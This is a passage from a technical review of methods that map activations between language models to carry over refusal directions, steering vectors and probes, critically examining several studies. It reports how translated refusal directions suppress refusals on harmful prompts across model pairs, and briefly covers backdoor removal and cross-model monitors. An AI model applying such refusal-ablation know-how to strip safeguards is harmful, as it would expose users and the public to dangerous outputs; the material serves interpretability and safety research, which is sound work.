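A more demanding test of a map is to run a model on its output. In model stitching, researchers run text through the early layers of one model, translate the activations with the map, and feed them into the later layers of another. If the combined model still predicts text well, the map has preserved much of the information the second model uses.

Chen and colleagues stitched together pairs of models of different sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained a map in each direction at the same time and penalized the two maps for failing to undo each other. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

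| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The researchers describe these results as close to the original models' performance and say that the weaker model limits them. That fits GPT-2, where the stitch from small to medium performs about as well as the small model alone, but not Gemma, where the stitch from 2B to 9B is clearly worse than either model. The loss rises from 2.36 for the 9B model to 3.28 for the stitched model, which means that the stitched model typically gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the 9B model gives it. The map must have lost information that both models have, or put it where the larger model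 can't use it.

A map from a smaller model to a larger one also can't reach every direction in the larger model. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the translated vectors span a subspace with at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. The map can't reproduce any part of the target's refusal direction outside that subspace, whatever data the researcher uses.

Chen and colleagues also translated steering vectors that make a Gemma model answer in a language other than English. The results clustered at two extremes, with almost no loss for some languages and almost complete failure for others. An average over languages would misleadingly suggest that translation preserves part of every vector's effect.

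### Steering with translated directions

Bello and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction transfers between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and fitted the map separately, on ten million tokens of general text and chat. They steered the models at a range of strengths and used GPT-4.1 to classify the answers to harmful prompts as harmless or harmful. They report that the translated direction had the same effect as the target model's own, whichever model it came from.

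Each point on the paper's curves averages 15 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the harmful prompts used to find the direction. The paper doesn't describe a control that sends random vectors through the map.

Their second test covered 13 multiple-choice tasks about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured how strongly Gemma-2-9B preferred one answer over the other, first when steered with its own vector and then with one translated from Gemma-2-2B. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks. But the researchers calculated these correlations across questions at a fixed steering strength, and the model favours one answer to some questions with or without steering. At zero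 strength, the correlation would be a perfect 1 because both sets would come from the same unsteered model. The correlations could therefore be high even if both vectors do very little. It would be better to compare how far each vector moves the average preference.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, report success in transferring interventions that affect refusal and that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones. They also built a harder task in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, to test whether an intervention can remove the backdoor and keep the knowledge. Their learned maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version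 could switch behaviours on and off.

According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Under a nonlinear map, the translation of a direction depends on the starting point. With $f(x) = x^2$, for example, a step of 1 changes the output by 1 when it starts from 0 and by 7 when it starts from 3. A flexible map can also learn more from its training examples than how one model's axes correspond to the other's. Bello and colleagues say that Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the same data that produced the steering vectors, so the maps had already been trained on the contrast they were supposed to carry over. Success under those conditions shows that the intervention can be rebuilt in the target model, but it is weaker evidence that the two models already represented the contrast in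 similar ways.

### Which layer corresponds to which

All these methods pair a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and models differ in depth. The usual rule is relative depth, which pairs the middle of one network with the middle of the other. Another rule pairs layers that are the same number of layers from the output. If the target has 16 layers and the source has 28, relative depth matches the target's layer 8 with the source's layer 14, and counting back from the output matches it with layer 20.

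Neither rule accounts for where a model handles refusal, which varied widely among the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Pairing layers at equal depth could match a layer where refusal is already clear with one where it hasn't yet formed. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose activations correlated most with it. For the two Gemma models, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, which is close to equal depth. Bello and colleagues say they chose layers of similar relative depth, but their Gemma maps connect layer 20 to layer 20, which is 77% of the way through one model and 48% through the other. If refusal steering worked as well as they report, the pairing within a family doesn't need to be exact. This could be because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so layers some distance apart still share much of their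 content.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide. Their method, MATCHA, builds each target layer from a weighted average of all the source's layers:

$$\tilde{x}_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{\ell j} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j} = 1 .$$

Here $x_j$ is the source model's activation at layer $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell j}$ is that layer's share in predicting target layer $\ell$. A small network computes the shares separately for each prompt. A matrix and a further nonlinear step, both shared across layers, then map the weighted averages of the source activations into the target model's activation space.

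The researchers fitted MATCHA on about 1,000 general instruction prompts for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models: three Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-2B. For 81% to 85% of new prompts, depending on the relative depth of the two models, the predicted activation was closer to the target's true activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. The best method that used one fixed source layer for each target layer achieved 69% to 76%. The gains were largest between models from different families. Maps to and from Gemma were consistently less accurate than the others.

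The learned shares mostly match layers by depth, early with early and late with late, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the researchers kept only the largest share for each target layer, accuracy dropped sharply, which they take as evidence that the correspondence involves several layers. This test exaggerates the drop because they removed the other layers after training, when the rest of the map had already adapted to them. Comparison with maps trained on one layer from the start is fairer, and it shows a smaller but still clear advantage for using several layers.

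Probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions in one model also worked on another model's translated activations, though not very well. Their average AUROC (guessing would score 0.5) was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. The comparison leaves out how each probe scored on its own model, so it doesn't show how much the translation lowered the scores.

### Refusal across seven models

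For refusal, Sudakov and colleagues had to work with a nonlinear map. They translated the target model's activations into the source's space, applied the source's direction there, and translated the result back. They also translated the activations to the source's space and back without editing them, and used the difference between the two results as the intervention. Taking the difference cancels any error common to both results, just as it cancels the offset in an affine map.

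The table gives the percentage of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set that each steered model answered in a way that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength for each pair on a separate set of prompts.

| Steered model | Llama 1B direction | Llama 3B direction | Llama 8B direction | Qwen 1.5B direction | Qwen 3B direction | Qwen 7B direction | Gemma 2B direction |
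|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | – | 89 | 89 | 37 | 51 | 90 | 84 |
| Llama 3B | 83 | – | 83 | 39 | 39 | 85 | 83 |
| Llama 8B | 81 | 75 | – | 21 | 25 | 83 | 59 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 80 | 67 | 76 | – | 73 | 64 | 71 |
| Qwen 3B | 72 | 46 | 62 | 31 | – | 66 | 67 |
| Qwen 7B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 15 | 22 | – | 56 |
| Gemma 2B | 32 | 26 | 25 | 9 | 6 | 29 | – |

Whether two models belong to the same family is a poor predictor of how well a direction transfers between them. Llama directions worked well in other Llama models, averaging 83%. But they also averaged 61% in the Qwen models, where directions from other Qwen models averaged only 45%. The direction from Qwen 7B worked better in all three Llama models than in either of the smaller Qwen models.

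The source model explains much more of the variation. Directions from Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B did badly almost everywhere, probably because they didn't work as ordinary refusal directions in their own models. For each source, the researchers searched positive and negative strengths for the one that produced the most harmful answers. In five of the models, the best strength subtracted the refusal direction, as expected. The strengths and matching scores in the paper's tables imply that in Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B the best strength added the direction, which should produce more refusals. Perhaps adding it disrupted the model's behaviour in some other way. The weak transfer from these two models is therefore poor evidence about whether Qwen and Llama represent refusal similarly.

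Part of the gap between families came from scale. The researchers also tested each direction at the strength that had worked best in its source model. In Llama 1B, the directions from Llama 3B and Llama 8B then reached 89% and 84%, while those from Qwen 1.5B, 3B and 7B reached 20%, 29% and 32%. Adjusting the strength raised the Qwen figures to 37%, 51% and 90%, which closed the gap for Qwen 7B but only narrowed it for the smaller two. For directions from those two models, the adjustment reversed the sign in six of the twelve cases, another sign that the original intervention wasn't clean. Adjusting the strength also requires observing how the target responds to harmful prompts, so the method doesn't rely only on translating what the source contains.

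Gemma's direction worked well in most other models, but no translated direction got above 32% in Gemma. Either the maps into Gemma are worse than the maps out of it, or Gemma is hard to steer this way with any direction. Knowing how well Gemma's own direction works in Gemma would help to decide between these explanations. But the paper reports results for native directions and untouched models only as averages over all pairs, so it gives no recovery score for any single pair. It also describes no control with random directions, and some of the harmful answers may come from models that would have given them without steering.

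Sudakov and colleagues conclude that MATCHA transfers refusal steering far better than the alternatives, which holds for the methods in their main comparison but not for a plain neural network included in their detailed tables. This network predicts all the target's layers from all the source's layers at once. Its HarmBench average works out at 57%, against 56% for MATCHA, even though it was substantially worse at matching activations. A map that reproduces the target's activations more faithfully therefore doesn't necessarily transfer refusal better.

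## How the data behind the map decides the result

A map can learn how two models correspond only along the directions in which its fitting prompts vary. If every prompt is a harmless question, the map may capture little of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Armstrong and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the prompts while keeping the method the same.

### The same method with different prompts

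The study used eleven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered source-target pairs. For each pair, the researchers fitted ridge regressions between the two models' residual streams, usually at the middle layer, after scaling every activation to length one. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, each time redrawing the prompts used to compute the directions and fit the maps.

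The general map was built from 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine fields, including school mathematics, programming and law. Other maps added 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions to these questions, used only those 512 instructions, or added similar prompts from other datasets. The narrowest map used only 600 school mathematics problems. None of the maps used labels for the prompts, and none of the 512 instructions were also used to define or test a refusal direction.

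The researchers also transferred two other tools using the same kinds of map. A correctness direction scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question, and they tested it on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A sentiment probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For these tools, they added answer candidates and reviews as prompts. The last column of the table gives the sentiment probe's accuracy, and the other columns give recovery. The targets' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

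| Prompts behind the map | Refusal, direction added | Refusal, direction ablated | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
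| Task prompts only | 101% | 79% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |

The prompts make a large difference in every column. For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions brought average recovery to 102%, and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. A more flexible map did not make up for leaving these prompts out, since a nonlinear map fitted on the ordinary questions also recovered 54%.

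Some of the averages are imprecise because the pairs share models. The 95% interval for the general map runs from 37% to 70% for refusal and from −23% to 46% for ARC. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but these didn't help much because they came without answers. The correctness direction applies to activations from a question followed by a candidate answer, which are a different kind of activation.

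Recovery improved less for ablation than for addition, rising from 71% to 82%. Ablation removes the same vector at every layer, so a direction carried over at the middle layer also has to match the target's direction at the other layers. Recovery was 101% when the researchers fitted a separate map for each layer and compared the results with the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

### Whether family and size matter

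Armstrong and colleagues argue that model family and size matter little compared with the data behind the map. When that data included harmful and harmless prompts, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. A direction transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B reached 101%, and one transferred from the 70B model to the 1B model reached 96%. When the data contained only ordinary questions, recovery averaged 58% within families and 53% across them, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

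Recovery varied far more between models under the general map. Averaged over sources, it ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over targets, it ranged from 28% for directions from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 69% for those from Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers contrast their results with those of Agarwal (2026). By their account, Agarwal found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. The researchers' two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering when the map's data included harmful and harmless prompts.

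The two studies may not conflict, because they measure different things. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal's main measure is a win rate, which counts whether steering has an effect at the best strength for each pair. Over 20 ordered pairs of five models, translated directions had a win rate of 71% and native ones 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The native rate suggests that Agarwal included many cases where steering works poorly even with the model's own direction, whereas Armstrong and colleagues excluded targets whose own refusal direction had little effect. A size threshold drawn from five models also depends on very few of them.

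The ARC results show a threshold similar to Agarwal's. Even with answer candidates in the map, correctness directions from the two models below 1.7 billion parameters recovered from −25% to 89%, while every source with 2.6 billion parameters or more recovered at least 86%. On ARC, the small models' own directions were hardly better than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, and in Llama-3.2-1B they were slightly worse. These models had no good correctness direction to transfer, although they had a working refusal direction. Size probably matters because it affects the quality of the source direction, so its importance depends on the concept.

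### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score for how well a map's fitting prompts cover a given direction. Suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, $y = Ax + b$, apart from random noise. Let $C$ describe how the source's activations vary on the fitting prompts:

$$C = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^{\top}.$$

With a ridge penalty of $\lambda$, the fitted map is then on average $W = A\,C(C + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Applying it to the source's direction $r$ gives

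$$W r = A\,\tilde{r}, \qquad \tilde{r} = C(C + \lambda I)^{-1} r.$$

The map therefore translates a shrunken version of the direction, $\tilde{r}$, instead of $r$ itself. Along an axis where the squared deviations of the fitting activations add up to $s$, it keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the direction's component. It keeps nearly everything where the prompts vary a lot and nothing where they don't vary at all. The coverage score is the length that remains:

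$$c = \frac{\lVert \tilde{r} \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Suppose a source model has two axes, and the fitting prompts vary widely along the first but not at all along the second. A direction at 45 degrees to both axes is (0.71, 0.71). The map keeps the first component and loses the second, leaving (0.71, 0), so the coverage score is about 0.71. If the two models share coordinates, the carried direction points along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the correct one.

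The score measures how much of the direction's length survives, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of the effect will transfer. The part that matters for behaviour could be in either component. Adding the carried direction would have no effect if refusal in the target depended only on the second axis, but it would work better than the native direction at the same strength if refusal depended only on the first.

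A similar example shows why a few prompts can help so much. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose the squared deviations from the average add up to 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The map keeps 99% of the first component and 50% of the second, so the same direction scores 0.78. Now add eight prompts that lie 1.5 units from the average along the second axis, four on each side. The total for that axis rises from 1 to 19, the map keeps 95% of the second component, and the score rises to 0.97. Because the deviations are squared, a few prompts far from the average along an axis can add more to its total than thousands that lie close to the average.

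The researchers also prove a limit on the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native directions:

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large if the true correspondence $A$ shrinks the refusal direction much more than other directions, because small errors in those other directions are then large relative to the mapped refusal direction. In the 45-degree example, $\kappa$ is 1 and the limit is exact. The proof assumes that the correspondence is linear wherever the prompts provide data. This seems roughly right for these models, since a nonlinear map improved the fit only slightly, and linear maps fitted on small neighbourhoods of similar prompts did no better than one global map.

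The table shows the average score and recovery for refusal (with the direction added) and for correctness on TruthfulQA. "A few task prompts" means 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts for refusal, and the candidate answers to ten questions from each dataset for correctness.

| Prompts behind the map | Refusal score | Refusal recovery | TruthfulQA score | TruthfulQA recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
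| Mathematics problems only | 0.46 | 2% | 0.32 | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and other datasets | 0.96 | 88% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and a few task prompts | 0.97 | 103% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Ordinary questions and all task prompts | 0.995 | 102% | 0.93 | 98% |

Over more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between score and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but only 0.45 for sentiment. The runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 3,500 for refusal use only seven sets of fitting prompts, each with 100 pairs and five seeds. The researchers describe the relation for refusal as similar to a threshold, with runs above 0.95 averaging 99% recovery and runs below 0.8 averaging 4%. But no set of prompts had an average score between 0.46 and 0.88, so the experiment can't show where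 recovery starts to rise. Similar scores also went with different recovery for different tools. On TruthfulQA a score of 0.64 went with 77% recovery, while on ARC 0.65 went with 43%.

Researchers can use the score to help decide whether the prompts are adequate, but not to identify which models will transfer well. Across pairs that all used the general map, the score's correlation with refusal recovery was −0.05. Armstrong and colleagues tried another measure for choosing a source, which also needs no labels. They replaced the target's activations on ordinary prompts with mapped ones and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

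### Why earlier maps failed in new domains

Coverage offers a different explanation for an earlier result from some of the same researchers. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps for 20 pairs of models on questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judged each map by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average activation in the test domain. Maps tested on the domain they were fitted on averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for mathematics. Maps from TruthfulQA scored −3.83 on mathematics, and maps from mathematics scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The maps failed to transfer between domains in all 20 pairs.

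*Thinking in Different Spaces* interprets these scores as evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces and that a map fitted on one domain interferes with the other. The later study repeated the test with nine domains. Maps fitted on one domain averaged 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. But a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, nearly matching the nine separate maps. Maps fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, averaging −0.62.

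These results show that the domains don't need separate maps, and that a map rarely works in a domain it has no data from. The domains could still occupy perpendicular subspaces. If mathematics problems varied along axes on which verbal questions stayed constant, a map fitted only on verbal questions would have no data about those axes, but a map fitted on both could still work for both.

The negative scores are weaker evidence of interference. Suppose a map always predicted the average activation of its fitting prompts, whatever the input. If the squared distance between the two domains' averages were twice the variance within the new domain, the map would score −2 there. In the later study, the researchers fitted a control map to shuffled target activations so that it could learn no real correspondence, and it scored −1.44. Much of the apparent interference could therefore come from the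 difference between the domains' averages.

Coverage may also explain why, in Chen and colleagues' experiments, some language-steering vectors transferred between Gemma models and others failed almost completely. Transfer worked better for languages that appear more often in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Gemma-2-2B's own Bulgarian vector achieved 31% accuracy, while the one transferred from Gemma-2-9B achieved 1%. A map fitted on similar text would have been based on few examples of Bulgarian. But the researchers report only a correlation, and vectors for rare languages could also transfer badly because the models represent those languages less consistently.

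Sudakov and colleagues fitted MATCHA on general instructions without harmful prompts, so poor coverage could have contributed to its uneven results between Llama and Qwen. Llama directions had less effect in Qwen2.5-7B than in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-7B also had the lowest recovery of any target under Armstrong and colleagues' general map, at 12%. Using harmful and harmless prompts for the map raised recovery to at least 97%. Qwen2.5-1.5B was a poor source of directions in both studies. Armstrong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's own refusal direction works well in that model, so the weak MATCHA results don't mean that it lacks one.

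However, Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit this explanation. It was the easiest target to steer through the general map and the hardest through MATCHA. Also, the 12% and 81% figures are for causing refusals, while the MATCHA figures are for suppressing them. Because MATCHA's map is nonlinear, the coverage score doesn't strictly apply to it. Coverage is a plausible reason for some of the weak results, and refitting MATCHA with a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts would test this.

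### What a recovery of 102% shows

A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could reach a recovery of 102% even if the two models didn't represent refusal in the same way. This follows from a standard property of ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Take a map fitted only on harmful and harmless prompts, and let $e_i$ be its error on prompt $i$. Least squares with an offset guarantees that, over the fitting prompts,

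$$\sum_i e_i = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i e_i x_i^{\top} = 0.$$

Let the label $z_i$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose it is a linear function of the source's activations on these prompts, $z_i = v^{\top}x_i + a$. Then

$$\sum_{i \in H} e_i = \sum_i z_i e_i = \Big(\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big) v + a \sum_i e_i = 0.$$

The errors average zero over the harmful prompts, and since they sum to zero overall, they also average zero over the harmless ones. The gap between the target's native difference in means and the carried one is the difference between these two averages, $\bar{e}_H - \bar{e}_B$, so the two directions are identical.

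A fitted map can recover the target's difference in means even if the source encodes only the label. For example, the source's activation could be a single number, 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Suppose that in the target, two harmful prompts produce (2, 7) and (4, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 3). The best-fitting map sends 1 to the harmful average, (3, 6), and 0 to the harmless average, (1, 2). It therefore translates the source's difference in means, 1, into the target's, (2, 4). Recovery would be 100%, although the source represents harm with a single bit and has no mechanism for refusal.

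The real experiment is less clear-cut. A ridge penalty leaves errors correlated with the source's activations, so those errors may not cancel. The researchers also computed the directions from fresh prompts, so the source has to separate harmful from harmless requests that weren't used to fit the map, and the difference in means has to be stable across samples. Both conditions seem likely to hold. The target's own direction recovers 97% when recomputed from only 16 prompts of each kind.

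Mixing in 5,400 ordinary questions weakens the result further, because a linear function would also have to distinguish the added prompts from all the others. The map fitted only on task prompts avoids this problem, and it recovered 101%. It was fitted on 512 prompts, far fewer than the number of entries in any of these models' residual streams, so almost any labelling of those prompts is a linear function of the source model's activations.

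Two results from Phi-3-mini suggest that the maps largely reproduce the target's own difference in means. After ablation of the model's own direction, it still refused 13% of harmful prompts when the direction was computed from ordinary activations, but 81% when it was computed from activations scaled to length one. Adding task prompts to the map's data lowered ablation recovery from 21–69% to 4–13%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the carried directions came to match the target's own scaled direction so closely that they failed in the same way.

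Recovery also differed between datasets with similar coverage. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts from the same collections as the native direction gave a coverage score of 0.97 and 103% recovery. Adding 512 prompts from other collections gave a score of 0.96 and 88% recovery. If the carried direction approximates the target's difference in means on the fitting prompts, it should depend on which prompts those are, even when coverage is equal.

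The paper partly anticipates the objection by comparing the transferred direction with tools built directly in the target model. With 16 prompts of each kind, the transferred direction recovered 103% and the target's own recovered 97%. Even the direction of greatest variation in the target's activations on those prompts recovered 92%. Because transferring a refusal direction saves no labelling, Armstrong and colleagues value it as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models.

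But the 102% recovery shows only that the source can separate harmful from harmless requests and that the target has its own working refusal direction, both of which were already known. It doesn't establish a common mechanism, and neither do the controls, because the researchers sent the random source directions only through the general map. A better control would shuffle the fitting prompts within each class, so that each harmful prompt in the source is paired with a different harmful prompt in the target. If recovery stayed near 100%, fitting the map would require only the prompts' categories, not matching prompts.

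The 54% from ordinary questions is more convincing evidence of a shared representation. Nobody chose those prompts to contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, yet the correspondence the map learned from them also held, in part, for refusal. The controls were close to zero under the same map. Given the interval of 37% to 70% and the wide variation between targets, "partly shared" describes the result better than the paper's title, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*.

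The same algebra applies to correctness, but answer candidates don't come sorted into correct and incorrect. On ARC, the direction of greatest variation in the target recovered −14% with 200 questions, compared with 88% for the direction carried over from the source. The source must have supplied information about which answers were correct, equivalent to about 25 labelled questions in the target. A researcher could also use the source to label the candidates and then compute a direction in the target from those labels. Without comparing the carried direction with that one, it's unclear whether the map contributes anything beyond the labels.

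### A claim of universal refusal circuits

Cristofano (2026) claims in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that different models share a low-dimensional refusal circuit. The argument uses twenty concepts, such as mathematics, legal language and negation. Cristofano computes a direction for each concept separately in every model by contrasting two sets of prompts. If refusal in one model is a certain mixture of these concepts, the hypothesis predicts that the same mixture will produce a working refusal direction in another.

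Cristofano tested this on eight pairs of models. Six pairs were drawn from two Qwen3-VL and two Ministral-3 models. The other two used a direction from Qwen3-VL-8B on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, and on GLM-4.6V, a reasoning model. Before the intervention, the target models refused 92% to 99% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, they refused no harmful prompts in the two pairs within a family and 1% to 14% in the other six. Accuracy on mathematics and programming tests never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points.

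The controls had much smaller effects. When carried from Qwen3-VL-8B to Ministral-3-3B, the mixture lowered the refusal rate by 81 points. A random direction lowered it by 2.1 points and a random pairing of layers by 5.6, while a mixture for mathematics raised it by 1.2. The size of the intervention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but these results don't show how much of the successful direction came from the source model.

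The claim depends on the rule that the target model receives no "refusal labels, harmful prompts, or refusal-specific supervision". But the method computes all twenty concepts in both the source and the target, and in the version dated 27 January 2026, some of the concepts defined in the appendix break this rule. One contrasts harmful requests with harmless fact-checking, and its harmful set consists of standard test prompts such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Another contrasts responses that comply with responses that refuse, and a third includes stock refusals.

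The method therefore computes the target's direction for harmful requests in the same way as a native refusal direction. If the mixture gave all its weight to that concept, the method would use no other feature of the source and would compute the target's own direction. The actual mixture is probably less extreme, but the paper reports that refusal correlates strongly with the concepts for deception and safety warnings. This is a more direct version of the problem with the 102% result, because the method explicitly includes the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

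The same objection applies to the similarity between models. Cristofano reports a correlation of 0.865 between the concept profiles of refusal in Qwen3-VL-2B and Ministral-3-14B. The profiles would be similar if each model's refusal direction lay close to its own direction for harmful requests, and that is nearly true by definition. Testing for a shared circuit would require removing the concepts that involve harm or refusal and checking whether the rest still reconstruct a working direction. Comparing the full mixture with the target model's harmful-request direction alone would also help. The published controls include neither test.

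## Detecting a concept and steering with it across models

Most of the experiments so far judged a transferred direction by whether it changed the target model's behaviour. A monitor only has to detect a concept from the target's activations. A direction that detects a concept well can steer badly, even in the model it came from, and a probe has to be transferred differently from a steering vector.

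### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

Suppose three harmless prompts produce the activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three harmful ones produce (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. But the first coordinate is a poor detector of harm, because it takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on harmless prompts and 2, 4 and 6 on harmful ones. Something unrelated to harm, perhaps the length of the prompt, raises both coordinates equally. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels this variation and leaves 0 for every harmless prompt and 2 for every harmful one. The best probe therefore points along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference in means.

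Suppose the model refuses when the first coordinate is high. Adding one unit of the difference in means raises that coordinate by 1. Adding one unit of the probe direction raises it by only 0.71 and lowers the second coordinate by 0.71, which may disturb something else. The probe subtracts the second coordinate to remove the irrelevant part of the first, but the second coordinate has no influence on refusal.

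The general formula uses the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes how activations vary around the average of their own group. If $r$ is the difference in means, the covariance-adjusted probe is $\Sigma^{-1}r$. Researchers usually have fewer examples than the activations have entries, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore use

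$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} r .$$

A large $\lambda$ removes the adjustment, leaving the difference in means, while a small $\lambda$ applies it almost fully. In the example, a $\lambda$ close to zero gives (0.71, −0.71). Setting $\lambda$ to the average variance per coordinate, 8/3, gives (0.89, −0.45).

Chance correlations can also pull a probe away from what the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes that predict a number. Along each principal component of the activations, such a probe has the weight

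$$\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose a component that the model uses has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while an irrelevant one has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the irrelevant component dominates. With $\lambda/n$ at 0.1, they become about 0.45 and 0.01.

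Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. They took the activations for two people, swapped their components along a probe's direction, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth for one person moved towards the other's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty chosen for its causal effect reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly to change the prediction.

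Testing a probe on new data doesn't always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose sharply on new examples. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalised one and still had almost no effect on the output. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering within one model. A direction for a source's authority, computed from facts about either states or countries, detected authority almost perfectly in facts of the other kind but had a negligible effect on which source the model relied on.

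### The two transfer rules

Transferring both detection and steering directions between models requires two maps, each fitted separately by the regression used in earlier experiments. One predicts the target model's activations from the source model's, $y \approx Fx + b$, and the other predicts the source's from the target's, $x \approx Gy + c$.

A steering vector is a displacement, so, as before, it goes forward through $F$ without the offset.

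A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. To apply the source's probe $w$ in the target, the researcher estimates the source's activation from the target's and scores the estimate:

$$w^{\top}x \approx w^{\top}(Gy + c) = (G^{\top}w)^{\top}y + w^{\top}c .$$

The carried probe is therefore $G^{\top}w$, the original probe $w$ multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map $G$. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change how the prompts rank, but it can change which ones cross an alarm threshold.

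Suppose the target is the same network as the source with its second axis stretched tenfold, so $F$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and $G$ divides it by 10. Under the correct rule, the probe (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.1), which undoes the stretch and gives every prompt its original score. Applying $F$ to the probe instead gives (1, −10), which magnifies a coordinate that is already ten times too large. With the six prompts from the earlier example, AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67. If the target differed from the source only by a rotation, both rules would give the same vector, so a test on such a pair would not reveal the mistake.

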